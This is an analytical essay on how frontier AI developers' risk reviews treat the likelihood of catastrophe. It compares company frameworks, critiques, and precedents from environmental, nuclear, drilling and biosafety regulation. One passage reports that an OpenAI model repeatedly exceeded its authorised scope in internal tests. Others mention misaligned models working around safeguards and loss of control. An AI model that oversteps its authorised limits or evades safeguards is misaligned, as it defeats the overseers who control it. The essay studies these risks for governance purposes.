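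Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. Under the policy, it plans stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and an outside review of any Risk Report from which it has removed important information. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

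### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI promises to estimate likelihood, but its decision on its most capable model seems to have depended mainly on safeguards. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it two days later. It gave only a small group access to the model's strongest cyber tools, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

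*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits OpenAI with committing to halt development at the Critical level if its safeguards fall short. To protect against misuse, OpenAI's framework aims to make the model resist attempts to get round its training, detect harmful use, and limit access to the riskiest functions to vetted people. These aims are sensible, but OpenAI did not specify how often the protections could fail before they counted as inadequate.

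Google DeepMind was the only company in the same study to cover all four dangers on the study's list: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But it tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It also set no criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment, because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. Before a general release, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate for each threshold the model has reached, but Google DeepMind did not say what probability of harm would be too high.

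### Models that companies held back

These reviews can stop a release, so they are more than a formality. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the delay to Mythos among the choices he made for safety, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that those choices came at substantial cost. In August 2026 the company said it had no plan to release a stronger internal model, which it called Model 2. This case is weaker evidence that a review had any effect, because companies also hold models back when they are expensive to run.

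OpenAI shelved an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company judged the model's behaviour with its safeguards and training in place, and decided it wasn't good enough. But the fault was common enough to show up in testing. A model that overstepped its limits once in ten million tasks would probably have passed the same tests, so although the decision shows that OpenAI will act on frequent failures, it reveals little about how the company treats rare ones.

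At the end of November, Amodei announced another delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standard it required before training.

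This decision is mitigation-focused, since the company is waiting for better safeguards rather than a lower estimate of risk. It is also cautious. A company with demanding standards for safeguards may hold back more models than one that estimates the remaining risk and is willing to accept a lot of it.

### How twelve frameworks scored

In the most systematic test of company frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI assessed twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from the risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published earlier that year. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process.

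Each company received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A company got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 25 for partial coverage with few details, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if nothing was missing. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. One researcher gave the first scores for the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another did so for governance, and two more checked all the results.

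The overall scores were low:

| | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent, and Cohere, the lowest, 8 percent. The right-hand column gives the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found anywhere for each criterion.

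The frameworks were weak on safeguards as well as analysis, so neglecting likelihood was not their only problem. The median score for safeguards was only four points higher than the one for analysis. The gap was wider among the best practices, at 54 percent for safeguards and 39 percent for analysis, so the industry did know more about describing safeguards than about working out how much risk they leave.

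No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm in numbers of deaths and dollars, and xAI set a line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but neither gave the probability of such harm that it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that at most 1 percent of attempts to bypass them succeed. None showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

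Companies also did little to look for dangers they hadn't already listed, and none scored above 10 percent for this. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

The scores are limited evidence about reviews. The researchers graded what companies had published, so a careful company that wrote little would do badly. A company with a good document could also ignore it. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results it had promised to share. A company could get credit for having a threshold even if the threshold was far too high. SaferAI used its own framework as the standard and had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The 34 percent score is for Anthropic's policy before the rewrite.

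### The MIRI critique

Three writers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects advanced AI to end in disaster by default, criticized the frameworks of early 2025 more harshly. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer looked at five companies and found that none stated how much remaining risk it would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. They write for themselves, not for the institute.

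Their main objection is that companies list dangers and guard against each one instead of estimating the total risk. They want a developer to state the chance that it failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, the chance that its tests missed one, and the chance that its safeguards will be inadequate. If these chances are 5, 5 and 10 percent, and independent, a developer could be fairly confident at every step and still have about a 19 percent chance that at least one step failed. Most such failures wouldn't end in a catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe is lower than that, but a developer that never combines the chances won't know how much it is relying on luck.

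Collman and colleagues also object to how companies write about test results. They change Google DeepMind's reference to models that "pose risks of severe harm" to models that "we assess to pose risks of severe harm", because a test shows only what testers managed to get a model to do. A policy that treats the result as the model's true ability doesn't allow for dangers the testers missed. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh had raised a similar worry about Anthropic's first policy, warning that a developer with a narrow idea of the threats could put a model in too low a safety level. Kasirzadeh suggested giving developers a financial stake in the accuracy of their own classifications.

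In its old policy, Anthropic said it had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody yet understood it well enough. In the same policy, the company promised to make a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried a substantial amount of risk. Collman and colleagues object that "we don't understand it" is not a reason to leave a danger out, though "the risk is below some percentage" would be.

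Part of the critique is out of date, because Anthropic now assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards. The complaint about numbers still applies. Collman and colleagues expect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable, and they think companies avoid making one for that reason. This reasoning depends on their view that disaster is likely, which they don't argue for in detail here. Their request would make sense even without that view, because a company that believes the risk is tiny could publish its figure and let others find the mistakes.

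### Why developers avoid fixed limits

Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its main argument for dropping that commitment is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the world could end up less safe. It therefore lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list by itself.

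The argument from competitors is strongest if the careful company's rivals are close behind and its own research makes everyone safer. Like other arguments from marginal risk, it is weaker for accidents with the company's own model, and a company can use it no matter how high the risk is. Anthropic has added two checks. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve any decision in which the argument plays a major part. The company must also admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

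Developers' other reason is that the science isn't ready. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it asks for a strong argument instead of a fixed list. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Cohere left nuclear weapons and loss of control out of its framework, citing immature research, although giving a wide range for a danger's probability is a better response to uncertainty than leaving the danger out.

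Outsiders disagree about whether Anthropic's rewrite was an improvement. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, prefers honesty about a company's constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't keep, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. The new policy is clearly better than the old one on whether reviews consider likelihood, but weaker on what must happen when the risk turns out to be high.

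### Pressure on the reviewers

Reviewers work for or alongside companies that are in a hurry and have so much at stake that they have a reason to prefer reassuring reports. Amodei says a six-week delay is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks's organisation had led a public statement against the company's risk-taking the day before.

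Yet not all of the pressure on a company favours silence. Anthropic raised its own risk rating three months before the sale, and nine days before the sale it announced that it had met its research threshold. Investors can sue a company that hides important risks in a prospectus, so candour there may also have been the safer commercial choice.

Haste can also make the tests worse. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Such tests make a model look less capable than it is. To avoid rushed work, the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, but this also lets a model's abilities grow for longer before anyone checks them.

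Outside reviewers are freer to disagree, but their reviews usually come later. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report and nearly four months after the date on which the assessed models were in use. METR's conclusion that the models might have crossed a threshold could influence Anthropic's next decision but not the one under review.

Auditors also need the company's goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reports. A panel advising the state's governor has suggested that officials license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Anthropic already bars its official external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and says they shouldn't depend entirely on it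 and similar companies for their income. These rules address money but not access, which a company can withdraw even from an auditor it never paid. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

The public can't easily tell whether that pressure has changed a result. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. He may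 be right, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement that the risk is low, and METR depends on Anthropic for the chance to make its next assessment.

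## How other fields have reviewed rare disasters

American officials have spent decades reviewing reactors, oil wells and experiments on dangerous viruses. Some of their rules focused on safeguards and others on how likely a disaster was. Some of the projects later went badly wrong, so researchers can compare what the reviewers considered with what happened, which nobody can yet do for an AI catastrophe.

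### Environmental review and the worst case

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they carry out or permit. If a project may do significant harm, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. If the agency isn't sure, it can write a shorter assessment, which may end in a finding of no significant impact. It can also exempt categories of routine work from both documents.

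Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency may rely on safeguards to reach a finding of no significant impact. Courts require these safeguards to "sufficiently reduce the impact to a minimum", a test that federal appeals judge Sentelle (2012) restated in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The agency also needs data showing why the safeguards will work, according to the *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act.

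This approach suits predictable harms better than rare failures. If a mine would put too much dust into the air, officials can measure the dust with and without water sprays. But a double-walled tank may stop nearly all ordinary leaks and still break in an earthquake, so a finding of no significant impact can be wrong if the agency did not consider such an event.

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) wrote a rule for cases where an agency lacked information that was essential to its choice (reprinted in CEQ 1986). The agency had to get the information unless the cost was exorbitant. If it couldn't, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was. This was close to an outcome-focused review. *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule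 for EISs* describes how the first appeals court to interpret the rule applied it to a planned port at Galveston, Texas, where a supertanker might spill its oil into a large estuary.

Agencies and businesses complained that the analysis had no natural end, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. An analyst could suppose that a tanker loses all its oil, then add a storm, then add that fish are spawning that week. The psychologist Paul Slovic, an expert on risk perception, told CEQ that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule* adds that people often brought NEPA lawsuits to delay projects they disliked. Yost (1983), who had led the drafting of the regulations at CEQ, defended the rule as one for "rare but important circumstances".

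The rule's mention of probability suggests an answer to the complaint about endless speculation, though the complaint has some force. Suppose a spill during a storm is 20 times less likely than a spill alone but only twice as damaging. The storm scenario then adds about a tenth as much expected harm as the spill alone. A reviewer can stop adding misfortunes to a scenario once they lower its probability much more than they raise the damage. The evidence of delay is also thin, since it consists mostly of complaints rather than measurements. Of the 184 comments CEQ received on its plan to replace the rule, 81 came from business and industry.

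CEQ replaced the rule in 1986, saying the old one could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency with missing information had to disclose the gap, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by accepted scientific methods. Agencies still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture". But CEQ no longer required them to weigh the project against the risk at this stage, leaving that to the final decision. It also rejected a request to make agencies state probabilities, though it encouraged them to include reliable ones.

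Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, reads the new rule as a probability threshold and doubts that it would change agencies' practice by itself. Requiring credible evidence can also put people who warn of an unprecedented danger at a disadvantage. In AI reviews, this requirement would exclude far-fetched scenarios, but it might also exclude loss of control until someone had observed it.

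### The ski resort case and the narrowing of 2025

The Supreme Court considered both safeguards and worst cases in a dispute about a ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service expected development around the resort to cut the local mule deer herd by perhaps 15 percent. The state's game department thought the herd could shrink by more than half. Most of the proposed remedies, such as zoning to protect the deer's winter range, depended on action by the county and the state.

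An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service, in reviewing a proposed ski resort, couldn't rely on safeguards that nobody had developed or assessed, and that it owed the public a worst-case analysis if it couldn't get better information. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (Stevens, 1989). It held that under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must discuss safeguards in enough detail for a fair evaluation of the harm, but needs neither a complete plan nor a worst-case analysis. Stevens wrote that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so the Forest Service could have approved the resort after an honest study even if it expected the area to lose all its deer.

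*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* points out that while the court was preparing its opinion, the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. The spill overwhelmed the clean-up effort. A worst-case analysis might not have kept the ship off the reef, but it could have shown in advance that the clean-up plans were too small.

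Environmental review became narrower in 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about how far a review should reach. It held that the agency approving a railway to carry oil out of Utah didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining at either end, because those were separate projects. CEQ withdrew its NEPA regulations the same year, including the clause on low-probability catastrophes.

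NEPA is more like California's SB 53 than a safety licence, because both laws require someone to study a danger but don't limit how much of it may remain. The railway decision shows that courts can narrow such a law without any change to its text. An AI reviewer who reasoned the same way could examine a model but leave out everything other companies build on it.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulators started from a list of accidents. For each of these *design-basis accidents*, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, a plant's owner had to show that the safety systems could handle it even if one component failed. Regulators considered worse accidents too unlikely to need study in environmental reviews. An owner could satisfy the rules without estimating how likely a meltdown was.

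The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than large pipe breaks did. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after a review panel found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

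Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. If American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 per reactor would have implied a 2.5 percent chance of any such accident. One accident can't refute the estimate, but the study's list of likely causes held up better than its overall probability. This is a reason for AI developers to build risk models even if they distrust the final number.

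Three Mile Island is also evidence in favour of rules about safeguards. The design rules required a strong containment building, mainly in case a large pipe broke. The actual accident was quite different, but the building still held in most of the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear effect on public health. A safeguard that blocks the last step before harm can therefore work against accidents that nobody listed.

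In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for how much risk may remain. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents kill 1 American in 2,000 each year and cancer kills 1 in 500, the yearly limits are 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. The NRC also proposed that the chance of a large radioactive release should be below 1 in a million per reactor per year. These are goals for regulation as a whole, and a plant that misses one doesn't automatically lose its licence.

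The goals for individuals don't account for how many people are exposed. A plant with a million neighbours can meet them as easily as one with a thousand, although an accident there could kill far more people. The goals also leave out harm other than death. The Fukushima accident of 2011 caused no prompt deaths from radiation, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A limit of this kind would work poorly for AI. If a model exposed all 8 billion people to a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million, each person's risk would be within the limit, but the expected deaths would be 4,000 a year.

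### What the court said about fuel-pool fires

Reactors produce used fuel that stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the United States has nowhere permanent to put it. In 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that plants could safely keep it on site for 60 years after their licences ended, instead of 30, and that a permanent store would be available "when necessary". Several states sued, and the appeals court rejected both conclusions in an opinion written by Sentelle.

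The NRC had concluded that future leaks from the storage pools would do no significant harm, partly because past leaks had done little. Sentelle replied that the past leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened, or through "sheer luck". The NRC also cited its inspections and 26 improvements that its own task force had recommended. Sentelle wrote that the improvements were untested, and that the argument from inspections amounted to saying that nothing would leak because the NRC was "on duty". A reviewer of an AI system who accepts a new filter because the developer promises to monitor it relies on much the same argument.

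A fire in a drained spent-fuel pool at a nuclear plant is much less likely than a leak but much worse. In a brief in *State of New York v. NRC*, opponents of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule argued that the agency did not deny that a fire would be catastrophic. The NRC had studied the probability at length and found it very low, but had not examined the consequences. The court held that an agency must also examine the consequences unless the probability is effectively zero. It also rejected the view that any probability above zero requires a full environmental impact statement, because the expected harm might still be insignificant.

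A made-up example shows why the probability wasn't enough. If a pool has a 1 in a million chance of a fire each year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year if a fire would cost $1 billion, and $500,000 a year if it would cost $500 billion. If 100 such pools operate for 60 years, the chance of at least one fire is about 0.6 percent, which few people would call effectively zero.

The NRC then suspended final decisions on reactor licences for about two years while it wrote a full impact statement. It again concluded that the risk from fires was small, this time after considering how bad they would be. In *State of New York v. NRC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to the new statement, including complaints about its assumptions and its treatment of safeguards. The duty to consider consequences therefore delayed licensing decisions without changing the conclusion about fires, but it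 also produced an argument that opponents could check.

### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Earlier government reviews had contained most of the facts needed to foresee the spill that followed, but those facts were spread across different documents. The government's Minerals Management Service (MMS) had reviewed the drilling in stages. It wrote impact statements for the national leasing programme and for a group of lease sales in the Gulf. A shorter assessment of the sale that included Macondo found no new significant impacts. When BP submitted its plan for the well, MMS exempted it from further environmental study, so nobody analysed the effects of a spill from that well.

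As early as 2000, MMS had described the danger quite well. It reported about seven blowouts, or losses of control over a well, for every 1,000 wells started, and estimated that stopping one in deep water could take up to 120 days. It also recommended more research on the consequences. But in the accompanying decision, MMS called an undersea release "a very low-probability event", noted that extensive safeguards were already required, and concluded that drilling didn't have to wait for the research.

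MMS also noted that there had been no major blowouts at the 901 deepwater wells drilled in the Gulf by 1995. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 300 wells. Companies had drilled 3,754 deepwater wells there by 2010, and at that rate about 12 of them would have had major blowouts.

In 2007 the US Minerals Management Service described spills of more than 1,000 barrels as "low-probability events". Yet in the same document it estimated a 69 to 86 percent chance of at least one such spill over 40 years from the leases in the central Gulf of Mexico. A later analysis raised the estimate to between 94 and 96 percent. A spill was almost certain across the whole programme, even though any one well was unlikely to cause one.

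The environmental reviewers considered spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels, and expected most of the oil to break down before it reached the shore. BP's plan for the well gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. A 60-day blowout at that rate would release 9.7 million barrels, nearly a thousand times the reviewers' larger threshold. Another part of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) compared the daily figure with BP's clean-up plan, but the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) found that the environmental documents never included it. BP stopped the flow after 87 days, and the government put the total at about 4.9 million barrels.

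MMS had not considered a spill of this size reasonably foreseeable, because it relied on the history of spills in American waters. Its documents mentioned the most relevant accident, Ixtoc I, but its statistics left it out. Ixtoc I was a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months.

It had many safeguards on paper, including more than 120 standard ones for matters such as air quality, shipwrecks and military zones, but a reviewer would have learned little about the largest danger by counting them. A proposal from 2000 to evaluate ways of preventing and containing spills does not appear in the later reviews. Of the special lease conditions that MMS had described, only the one on protected species applied to BP's area.

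The exemptions dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was common, and the law gave MMS only 30 days to decide on a drilling plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* reports that MMS seems to have followed its own procedure, but that the same plan would probably have received a closer review in another part of the Gulf. AI developers could make a similar mistake by relying on the analysis of an earlier model. Anthropic's rule of separately analysing only significantly more capable models avoids repeated work, as long as somebody notices when the earlier analysis no longer covers a new model.

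After the disaster, the Department of the Interior told its staff to stop exempting deepwater wells like Macondo and required more information about possible blowouts. CEQ recommended that future reviews analyse catastrophic spills even when they are unlikely. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wanted a new approach to risk assessment and an independent safety agency. It also warned against fixing only the faults that this accident exposed.

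### Where wells and reactors are a poor guide

Engineers have long failure records for oil wells and reactor parts, but AI reviewers have no such records for catastrophes. If 50 frontier models had been released without a catastrophe, reviewers could use the rule of three to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance per release was below about 6 percent. Even that assumes the fiftieth model was no more dangerous than the first.

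Physics also limits how bad a spill or meltdown can be. Engineers can estimate a well's greatest possible flow from the pressure and the rock, and they know how much radioactive material a reactor contains. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the most harm a general-purpose model could do. An oil well also doesn't adapt to get around its safety equipment, whereas people who want to misuse a model will keep trying new approaches, and a misaligned model might too.

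These differences make it harder to estimate risks from AI, but they don't excuse repeating the mistakes made in the Gulf. MMS failed to combine numbers the government already had, and an AI developer can make the same mistake even with much poorer data. For example, one team may know how often a filter fails while another knows how many users have tried to get around it.

### Dangerous research in biology

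Dual-use research, which could help people do good or harm, is a closer comparison. Its reviewers also have to consider deliberate misuse, unprecedented accidents, and information that can't be recalled once it is public.

Scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines the next year, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Research went ahead, no known epidemic resulted, and the NIH later relaxed the rules. However, it is unclear how much the safeguards helped, because most of the experiments may have been harmless anyway.

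In 2011 two research groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy covering seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. If a covered project raised concern, officials and researchers had to write a risk mitigation plan, which might add laboratory precautions or change the experiment. Officials could refuse funding if the plan wasn't enough, but reviews usually ended with a plan. The policy's list left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, so dangerous work on them could fall outside it.

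In 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while it considered whether anyone should do them. Scientists disagreed enormously about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a rate far too low for any argument about human error to support.

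Funding resumed in 2017 under a different kind of review. When a proposal was likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, a government panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. Good containment was still required but was no longer enough. The stricter review had little effect, though, because the funding agency decided which proposals to send to the panel and sent only a handful.

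A policy published in 2024 combined the two approaches, with mitigation plans for a broad class of research and a risk-benefit review for the most dangerous part. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order required officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible in ways that could have serious consequences for society. The suspension prevents harm from the experiments it covers, but it also stops any that would have helped prepare for a natural epidemic.

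The government's power over this research comes mainly from funding it, so these policies largely didn't cover privately funded laboratories. The 2025 order called for a separate plan to deal with them. This gap would matter much more for AI, because the companies that build frontier models fund their own work.

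## Options for setting the scope of a review

A regulator can keep an ordinary review of safeguards and add steps that make reviewers consider rare catastrophes. Several such steps are available, and they differ in cost and in how they can go wrong.

### A finding before the safeguards count

Reviewers could estimate how likely each catastrophe would be without safeguards, and record the estimate before anyone tests the safeguards. The hypothetical Systems A and B have equally good safeguards, so only such an estimate would reveal the hundredfold difference between them.

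The figure would also help if a safeguard later failed. Suppose System B's developer discovers that its safeguards have been off for eleven months, much as Anthropic discovered a gap of that length in its filters. System B has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards, so the chance over those months was about 0.9 percent instead of 0.09 percent. Without the earlier estimate, the developer would not know how much the failure had raised the risk.

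A review mainly requires experts' time. Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a safeguard. They can test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, but they can't easily test what the model would have learned from biology papers that the developer left out of the training data. One workable rule is to count a measure as a safeguard if someone could switch it off, and otherwise to treat it as part of the model.

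A company could also work backwards from the limit to choose its estimate of inherent risk. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and its safeguards remove 90 percent of the risk, it only has to report an inherent risk of 1 in 1,000. This would be harder if a separate team submitted that estimate before the safeguard tests began. Even so, thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and says Anthropic already writes one document for California's law and another "for real".

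### Depth set by the worst credible outcome

Fully reviewing every AI system would waste most of the reviewers' time. They could instead spend a day on each system working out the worst outcome it could credibly cause, then fully review only those that could cause a catastrophe. For example, if 200 systems arrive in a year and ten need a full review of 60 working days each, this approach takes 800 working days, compared with 12,000 for fully reviewing all 200.

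In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also calls for a law with light duties for low-risk systems and more demanding ones for riskier systems. How well such a law would address rare catastrophes depends a lot on how officials sort the systems. If they sort by the harm a system usually does, one that is harmless except for a small chance of starting an epidemic could end up in the lowest-risk group.

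Mistakes in the quick sort do the most damage, because a system put in the wrong group never gets a closer look. BP's Macondo well was exempted from further environmental study in a similar way. Calling an outcome "credible" also involves an unstated judgement about how probable it is. Reviewers could make that judgement more open by asking for evidence of each step towards the outcome.

Sorting frontier models by whether they need a full review may save little time. If every new model could credibly help someone start a pandemic, they would all need one. Reviewers would then have to save time in another way, for example by concentrating on how a model differs from the last one they examined.

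### An open search beside a fixed list

If a review covers a fixed list of dangers, developers know what to prepare for and reviewers can compare models. But nobody looks for dangers that aren't on the list. Reviewers could keep the list and reserve some of the review time, perhaps a fifth, for testers to look for others.

An open search has no natural end, which was the main complaint about worst-case analysis in American environmental law. Setting a time limit in advance keeps the search from going on indefinitely, but reviewers still won't know how much they have missed. They can estimate this roughly with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search separately. If one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it found about half of all hazards, the total is about 30. Together the teams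 have found 25, so about five remain.

This estimate will often be too low. Some hazards are obvious to everybody and others are hard for anyone to see, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. If 12 hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would be only 25, and the teams would have found 23 of them. Rare catastrophes are probably among the hazards both teams are likely to miss.

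If testers discover a new danger but the release rules cover only the dangers on the list, the developer can note the discovery and release the system anyway. To prevent this, the rules would need to require an estimate for any new danger and hold it to the same standard of evidence as the other estimates.

### A floor for unlikely scenarios

Reviewers who run an open-ended search will collect some far-fetched scenarios. They can set a probability floor, such as 1 in a million per year, and ignore any scenario less likely than that.

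Ignoring all scenarios below a single probability floor is harmless for moderate disasters but not for enormous ones. With a floor of 1 in a million a year, reviewers could ignore a scenario that would kill 10,000 people, which amounts to almost 0.01 expected deaths a year, but also one that would kill a billion people, which amounts to almost 1,000. If reviewers instead ignored only scenarios with fewer than 0.01 expected deaths a year, the floor for a billion deaths would be 1 in 100 billion a year, and no analysis of an AI system is reliable enough to show that a probability is that low.

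A probability floor works best when reviewers have a specific reason for dropping a scenario, such as a step that would require a material nobody can obtain. They should record the reason, since it may stop being true. They should also apply the floor to whole classes of events, so that nobody can exclude a danger by splitting it into many scenarios that each fall below the floor.

### Limits across many releases

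Even if every release meets a strict risk limit, the releases together may not be safe. If 300 releases each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3 percent. In general, for *n* independent releases with a chance *p* each, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *np* when *np* is small.

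Adding up the separate chances gives the highest possible total, which is 3 percent here, and assuming independence can't give a higher figure. If the releases tend to cause catastrophes in the same circumstances, the total is lower than it would be under independence. The 3 percent limit holds only if the estimate for each model includes the harm it might do in combination with others.

It matters more whether 1 in 10,000 is the chance per release or per year. If it is per year and all 300 models stay in use for five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14 percent.

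A regulator could keep the total risk of catastrophe from 300 releases below 1 percent by limiting the risk from each release to about 1 in 30,000. But the regulator has to guess how many releases there will be, and if companies made 900, the total risk would be about 3 percent. A developer could also split one large upgrade into ten small releases, each just within the limit.

A yearly budget avoids both problems. If the whole industry may add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, a release with a chance of 1 in 10,000 uses a tenth of the budget, and one with a chance of 1 in 100,000 uses a hundredth. Developers would have a reason to make a model safer than the minimum. But they would also have a reason to hurry, because the budget might be used up by the time a safe model was ready in December. The budget also needs an administrator who can see every company's estimates, since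 each company knows only its own.

### Earlier and repeated reviews

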